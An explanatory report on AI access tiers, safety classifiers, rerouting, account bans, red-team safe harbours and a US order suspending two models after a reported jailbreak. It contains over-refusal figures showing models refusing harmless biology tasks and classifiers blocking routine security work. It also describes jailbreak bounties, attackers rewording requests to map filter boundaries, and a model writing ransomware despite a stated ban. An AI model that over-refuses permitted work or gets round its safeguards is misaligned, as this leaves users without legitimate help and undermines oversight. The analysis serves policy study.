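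All of this follows from the text, which also makes clear that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. The bank will probably succeed, but that is an inference from how closely the accepted documents match what large banks already produce. It probably would not need Specialized Access to test its website or payroll system. It might need it to test the infrastructure for transfers between banks, in which case the US government would take part in the review. The bank can also apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Red, but the rules give little basis for predicting whether it would be approved.

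The testing firm has two employees and registered as a business eight months ago. Anthropic has a route for small firms, but it requires a registration at least one year old, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. The firm's registration is too recent to qualify, however skilled its owners are.

It may still qualify as an ordinary testing firm, a category with no minimum age. It needs one credential in its own name, not an employee's, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A firm credited with discovering a flaw could therefore apply for Red Team Access in its first year.

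Without such a credential, the firm can apply for Defense Access, which has no stated minimum age but does not cover penetration testing. Even with Red Team Access, it would need the second approval before it could use Claude for clients, who are presumably most of its business. The firm will therefore probably do its first few months of client testing with the public models or another company's tools.

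OpenAI's pages set no minimum age for firms, and they allow tests on other people's systems with explicit permission. But OpenAI forbids firms from using Daybreak for customers and directs those with outward-facing work to its partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* includes "customer engagements" among the things partners may do. A firm that tests customers' systems would therefore probably have to become a partner, though the rules are not conclusive.

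The maintainer looks after a small program that thousands of websites use, and has only a digital driving licence and a photocopy of an expired passport. Individuals can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, and they need a physical, unexpired government photo ID. Anthropic rejects digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so the maintainer cannot pass the check under the current rules. The help form might lead to an exception, but Anthropic does not promise one. Registering a company would not help, because whoever applies for an organisation also needs an accepted ID.

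A software foundation with Defense Access might be able to get around this by adding the maintainer as a user to work on code it is responsible for. Its administrator can add users without a new application, and Anthropic doesn't mention a separate ID check for each of them. This workaround is an inference from the rules for organisations, and Anthropic could object to it.

At OpenAI, the maintainer would need to pass an identity check, pay for a plan and buy a security key. The Daybreak help pages do not list which identity documents OpenAI accepts, so it is uncertain whether the maintainer would pass the check.

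### Proportionate access and the choice of defenders

The best argument for tiers is that releasing a model to everyone and withholding it entirely both work badly. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as the people who had to repair thousands of flaws. If it had kept the model to itself, the flaws would have stayed in place until somebody else found them. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They would leave modest educational models open to anonymous users and reserve the strongest systems for vetted organisations whose use is recorded.

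The three applicants show a weakness in applying this principle to people. An identity check can admit a criminal with a valid passport and will reject an honest maintainer without one. Certificates and client references are better evidence of someone's purpose, but they favour people who already have a career in security. Companies partly compensate by monitoring what users do after approval, which is why Anthropic insists on keeping data.

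Critics object more to the seller running the tiers than to the tiers themselves. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because access to their models now affects which security firms can compete. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model leaves defenders dependent on a vendor's private decisions about who gets access, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the model's results. The paper favours verified access for a broad group of defenders and gives OpenAI's programme as its example.

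OpenAI had made the same objection in April, when it wrote that it was not appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It replaced human judgement with automated checks, which may make decisions more consistent. But OpenAI still chooses the checks, and applicants have no one to appeal to because its support staff cannot correct the results.

The US government's role in Specialized Access complicates access for defenders abroad. A European power company that wants to test its own grid with Mythos at that tier must pass a review involving a foreign government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need both access to such abilities and independent control of them. It urges governments that host AI developers to encourage schemes that protect or prioritise access for allied countries' national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators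 and incident responders. Anthropic has said it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers instead of developers and to publish the criteria and evidence each tier requires. Anthropic suggested something similar in April, saying that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for large-scale cybersecurity work. Such a body could also hear appeals, the most obvious gap in both companies' programmes. It would probably be slower than a company that aims to answer in two days, which is a serious drawback when a flaw can be dangerous within hours. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to keep making the first decision and an outside body to review contested refusals.

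Anthropic has responded to its critics mainly by widening access. In August it began offering the results of Mythos 5's work to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a list of suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, and began working with security companies to build the model into their tools.

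This suits a hospital that wants safer software and doesn't want to write exploits. It does less for a penetration tester, whose job is to find out whether an attack would succeed. The October tiers offered testers more, since any individual with a paid plan and an accepted ID could apply to use Mythos itself for defensive work.

Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. The fund pays in Claude credits, which cover finding flaws and drafting repairs but not a volunteer's time. That limit matters because Anthropic had said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Part of the fund is for automating repairs, which could ease that bottleneck. The first grants go to a few organisations that help maintainers, so the volunteer without an accepted ID will benefit only if one of those organisations takes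 an interest in their software.

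## Automatic blocks, rerouting and account bans

Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT never apply for an access tier. For them, a classifier applies the rules by labeling requests and answers as allowed or suspect. It cannot check a user's credentials or employment, so it relies mainly on the text.

### A question about snake venom

Suppose a pharmacologist asks Fable 5 to turn a molecule from snake venom into a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions that scientists developed a real drug, captopril, from venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic treats molecular design as dual-use, so the classifier will probably flag the request.

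A flagged request to Fable 5 is usually rerouted to a different, typically weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8, as they did at launch, while biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original request can trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation.

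The check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a passage in an attached paper can trigger rerouting even when the question is harmless. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they can reword the message. Developers who connect their own software to Fable through Anthropic's API get no substitute model unless they set one up.

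The pharmacologist may also have to pay for the refused request. Anthropic charges API prices for refused biology requests even if Fable has not written anything yet, but not for cybersecurity requests refused at that stage. If Opus then answers, that answer costs extra. Anthropic says charging for refusals disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it does so in the categories where false positives are rarest.

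Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and it may ban them for repeated violations. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so one employee's prompts can lead to a warning for everyone. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, though Anthropic cautions that replies are taking longer than normal. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for unusual activity, its members can request a review.

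### OpenAI's switch to GPT-5.2

OpenAI began rerouting suspect coding requests in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that screened for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Many of these checks applied to whole accounts, so a user could lose the newer model for ordinary programming too. To get it back, the user had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, which required an identity check for individuals. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests.

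At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line coding tool showed a notice about the switch. OpenAI promised notices in its other coding products within days, but until they arrived, a programmer could be using the weaker model without knowing it. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user accused the company of locking people out with false alarms and complained that their choice of model was no longer really a choice.

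OpenAI removed both models from Codex subscriptions in June (*GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*). For its specialised security models, OpenAI's API now cuts off access instead of substituting a weaker model. *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests return an error that names the cybersecurity policy. If an organisation gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's activity. A customer who cannot wait for the seven-day suspension to end has to contact support.

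Customers OpenAI has approved for these models are still subject to the automatic checks. A suspension is more disruptive than rerouting, but it is easier to notice, because a rerouted answer can look like a normal one.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Wrong blocks can far outnumber correct ones even when a classifier is accurate, and they can fall disproportionately on one group of users. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, 100,000 of them from security workers. If the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of the security workers' requests and 0.1% of the rest, it blocks 10,000 legitimate requests from security workers and 9,900 from everyone else. Security workers then receive about half of the wrong blocks, although they send only 1% of the legitimate requests.

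If the service also receives 1,000 malicious requests that day and the classifier catches 95% of them, it makes 20,850 blocks in total, of which only 950, about 4.6%, are correct. This share is low mainly because attacks are rare. Even if the classifier were as accurate for security workers as for everyone else, it would still make 10,000 wrong blocks, and only 8.7% of all blocks would be correct.

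These invented numbers also show why a ban should not follow automatically from a count of blocks. A security worker who sends 20 requests a day would get two wrong blocks daily, while anyone else sending 20 would get one about every 50 days. With a fixed threshold, the security worker would reach a warning or a suspension much sooner.

Some of the errors are deliberate, because Anthropic blocks many requests it considers probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable's classifiers are meant to block ransomware in all cases, and penetration testing until Anthropic can better identify legitimate testers. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems. Anthropic does not intend to block debugging, log analysis or security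 incident response, but some of that work falls within the margin too.

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during his first tests of Fable 5, the model passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said such fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both accounts can be accurate, because fallbacks can be rare overall and still constantly interrupt people in one profession.

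In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security worker Graham Helton (2026) describes encountering both kinds of error within days. In April, Claude Code blocked his request to look for patterns in the settings of Git, a common tool for managing code. The notice cited the cybersecurity policy and linked to a form for Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic approved him a few days later. It said that ransomware remained off limits, but Claude then wrote ransomware for him.

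### Measured error rates

The lowest published rates come from classifiers with a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real traffic of Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 5,000 in every 10 million, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Some flags are justified, so the share of traffic blocked by mistake must be lower.

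Fable 5's biology filter was far broader, blocking almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change most helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or homework. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable 5 for professional work in virology, toxicology or drug design. It has since opened a separate verification programme for life scientists.

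*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to assess biological sequences for hazards. A refusal here means that the model declined the task, not that it identified a danger.

| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, but the small difference in how many toxins they refused could be due to chance. So a model that refuses more legitimate work does not necessarily offer much more protection. Haiku refused no harmless sequences, but it also refused no toxins, so its results don't show that it can tell the two apart.

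The traffic and session figures are averages over all users, so they would not show a higher error rate among particular groups, such as toxicologists or people writing in Swahili. Those differences would be visible only if a company published its error rates by language and by field of work.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025), and *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, repeats the company's appeal figures for that period. The percentages in the table are calculated from these rounded counts.

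| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

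The totals include bans on all grounds, such as opening an account in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so they do not measure classifier errors alone. The jump in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic banned people less carefully in 2026 or that it reviewed their appeals more generously.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that nearly all bans were right, or that wrongly banned people gave up, did not know how to defend themselves, or had a reviewer who repeated the original mistake.

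About 3.5% of bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and all the unappealed bans were justified, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, since someone who opens hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

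Outside reviewers can reach very different conclusions from a company's own staff. The Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears complaints about social media, ruled for users in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People who take a complaint that far probably have better cases than most, so the platforms' overall error rate is likely lower. The centre covers Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, among others, but not Claude or ChatGPT.

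OpenAI's headline figures do not allow a similar calculation. *Trust & transparency* lists government data requests and 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also publishes complaint data in spreadsheets required by the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, but the latest ones cover 2025 and only users in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions in these spreadsheets and may record several actions over one piece of content. A reversal rate based on them would therefore not be comparable with Anthropic's.

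OpenAI has acknowledged wrongful suspensions. On 5 June 2026 it restored access for a group of users within three hours of opening an investigation, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Later that month, a paying customer wrote in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* that OpenAI had restored their account with an apology, but that their subscription had ended. After a user complained in another thread, *Account Deactivated*, that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a fault had closed some accounts. When a company restores accounts on its own initiative, the mistaken suspensions may never appear among its successful appeals.

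### Researchers who test by attacking

Bans are a particular problem for independent safety researchers. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon or produce hate speech, they have to ask it to, so a classifier receives the same words that a malicious user would type.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, the image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its images copied existing films and artwork. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars. The paper also described less visible effects, such as researchers choosing safer topics or sharing findings only with friends. This evidence came from the authors and their colleagues, so it left out people whom the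 rules had deterred from starting such research.

They proposed two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on privacy, harm and the reporting of flaws. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under laws against computer hacking and bypassing copy protection. It would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

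A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' access to their accounts. Companies could let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance, or offer an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension. The main difficulty is that an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered that anyone who broke the rules would lose protection, and that an organisation vouching for researchers would be responsible for any misuse by them. They insisted that companies should not alone decide who was acting in good faith.

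OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if a third party sues over authorised work. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

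Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but it does not cover adversarial testing of models. Anthropic also decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, the arrangement that Longpre and colleagues opposed.

The companies have gone further in protecting access, but only for researchers they select. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free use of a test version of its latest model for authorised attacks. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get Anthropic's consent before publishing any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic runs a separate programme for reporting ways around Fable 5's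 cybersecurity filters.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI selects participants in its biology programme from applicants, and it has raised the programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

These programmes are useful for finding holes in a filter, but they do much less for researchers who want to study political bias or copyright, or to publish a result that embarrasses the company. Those researchers still need protection from a ban that doesn't require them to agree to secrecy first.

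### How much a notice should reveal

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that would downgrade some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the users affected. It disclosed this deep in a 319-page safety document, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). AI researchers objected, and on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the downgrades visible.

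Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy, which it gave in a statement reproduced by Willison. If a safeguard is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice disappears, and so learn where the boundary is. Building a visible filter that withstands this probing takes time. Anthropic believed that a hidden filter could have a narrower target and would make very few mistakes. Secrecy might therefore have meant fewer wrong blocks for legitimate users.

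But those users could not have reported the blocks that remained. Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its filters, so mistaken blocks that users can't see are likely to last longer. A researcher comparing AI models might also have recorded the weaker model's answers as Fable's and published a false result. Willison welcomed neither version and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

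A notice can be useful without revealing the filter's exact score or the phrase that caused the block. Users need to know that a block occurred, which broad policy it fell under and which model answered. Attackers can still learn something from repeated notices. A company can make probing expensive by charging for refusals, as Anthropic does for some, but biologists with legitimate questions pay the same charge.

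Companies still disclose less about account decisions than about decisions on single requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards but does not list them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) does not promise notice, saying only that the company "may" tell users why it acted and "may" reassess the decision if they appeal. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action.

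European law is firmer. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users about moderation decisions and explain them, and it lets users challenge decisions that affect their content or accounts, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions since the Act took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both report under the Act for some of their services, but it is uncertain whether rerouting a private question to a weaker model counts as a decision users can challenge.

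## The US order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within five hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer worldwide. This was the first time the US government had used export law to control access to a particular AI model.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Accounts differ on how far the government had agreed to the release. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. A similar source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected.

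Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a White House call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

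On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and both models were offline by about 10 pm. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, a decision first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

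### An export that stays in the country

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter instead covered every destination and every foreign person, wherever they were.

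A foreign person, or foreign national, is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The legal term also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States is a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats the release as a shipment to the person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa opens the source code of a controlled program, the law treats this as an export to Canada even though the code has not left California.

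If the same engineer asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer but never see the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to call that a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology itself, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions to the same effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

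The government could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Another theory treats the answers themselves as controlled technology when they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this theory arguable, but it would treat only dangerous answers as exports. To ban foreigners from asking Fable 5 about tax law or grammar, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

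Lutnick's choice of rule adds to the difficulty, because he relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities gave him a factual reason to worry about those services, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis is unprecedented. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, and weakest for ordinary customers, who were almost everyone it affected.

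### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic already refused service in some countries based on users' location, but it had no reliable way to tell their nationality in real time. Even the photo ID it requires from some security professionals would not have been enough, since a driving licence usually doesn't prove citizenship. Nationality was even harder to check for business accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees or contractors who never log in to it.

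Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, so Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the order more visible and gave American customers a reason to oppose it. But the technical problem was real, and Lutnick's second letter avoided it by exempting the foreign employees of approved institutions, so those institutions did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

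| Group | What it lost | When it could return |
|---|---|---|
| The general public and businesses, in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Approved US companies and government agencies | Mythos 5 | After approval on 26 June |
| Other members of Project Glasswing, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Permission to use either model | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 from 30 June |

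Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. The change was a nuisance for someone drafting emails, but a firm that had built Fable 5 into its products had to find every place where its software called the model, choose a substitute and perhaps retest its products. Greenberg Traurig also advised clients to keep records of when they cut off access, in case they had to show they had complied. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability.

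The ban on foreign staff could have worked against the government's aim. Rozenshtein points out that it risked shutting out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault. In the longer term, such a rule would make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad. The ban did not apply to foreign-born employees who had become US citizens or permanent residents, but it covered many of their colleagues.

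Glasswing members probably kept the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue, and the passage of Lutnick's letter that Harvard Law Review quotes names only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic did not mention Mythos Preview by name, so this is an inference. If it is right, Glasswing members, the most important defenders, lost an upgrade but kept a model that had already found thousands of flaws. Defenders outside Glasswing lost more, because Fable 5 was the first model of that class they had been able to use.

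US government agencies were among the institutions approved on 26 June, so the order had presumably cut off some of them too. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. It is unclear whether the order interrupted that work, since the agency may have been using the older version.

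Foreign customers had the most reason to reduce their long-term reliance on US models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by former export-control official William Reinsch, notes that strict US controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers, and other countries to develop them. American customers could expect Washington to restore service eventually, but a hospital in Seoul or a bank in Paris had no such assurance, and on 26 June it could see that American institutions came first.

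### What the jailbreak showed

In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave no facts to support the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation. He wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

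Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, unlocking one specific behaviour and leaving the other safeguards in place. It had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws.

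The second account also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had gone beyond identifying a flaw and written code that demonstrated how to exploit it, which the first account had not mentioned. This makes the government's alarm easier to understand, but Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used another product to produce the same demonstration that evening.

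Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally need. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so by Anthropic's account the department's own researchers approved of safeguards that its secretary had considered inadequate.

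The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a sufficiently broad jailbreak of Fable would give any customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected partners. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Amazon did not reach those abilities, but a more patient attacker might have obtained much more from Fable than from Haiku, so showing that Haiku can reproduce Amazon's results does not answer this worry. Anthropic replied that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

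In June the government disclosed no evidence that anyone had come close to one. Based on what both sides made public, Amazon's finding justified a prompt repair and closer monitoring but fell well short of justifying a worldwide shutdown.

Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. The agency had lost some trust in Anthropic after the company added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Fortune (2026) also mentions a report that people in China were suspected of having gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with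 the company. If these concerns drove the order, Anthropic's response in the first hours did not address them.

### The price of the reversal

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of attempts. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the fix inconveniences programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

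Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic when he lifted the controls, according to DW: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

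These terms are hard to reconcile with the reasons for the order. During the talks, officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but Lutnick accepted much less. On the day he lifted the controls, Anthropic said it still expected people to find jailbreaks, most of them minor. If one narrow jailbreak made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell on 12 June, the next one should do the same by the same reasoning.

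None of the three commitments required Anthropic to check users' nationality, although access by foreigners was the whole legal basis of the order. The promise about future models did not fix Fable 5. The terms make more sense if officials wanted a say in later releases as well as a technical fix. The day after the order, Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who called it "a de-facto licensing regime", and reported an administration official's view that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Early access to future models could still be good for security, because it would let the government find problems before hundreds of millions of people depend on a product.

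Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first, since weaker models gave the same results. Such a scale could prevent some disputes by letting a government and a developer agree in advance which scores justify a repair and which justify a withdrawal. But the criteria Anthropic proposed support its own side of the June dispute. A government worried about undiscovered jailbreaks might want to add a criterion for the strength of the model behind the filter.

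### Ninety minutes, and no reasons in writing

Accounts still differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on 12 June, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began with the formal order in the late afternoon. Even by the official's account, the letter came only about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent.

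Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had paused access or moved to fix the fault. If that is true, Anthropic's attitude influenced the penalty. With a published standard, the company would have known beforehand what it had to do, and each side would have found it harder to blame the other's attitude.

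Anthropic knew something about the evidence behind the order. Amazon had sent it the finding, officials described some of their evidence orally, and the company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Customers knew far less, because they could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and even then they could not learn the evidence behind it.

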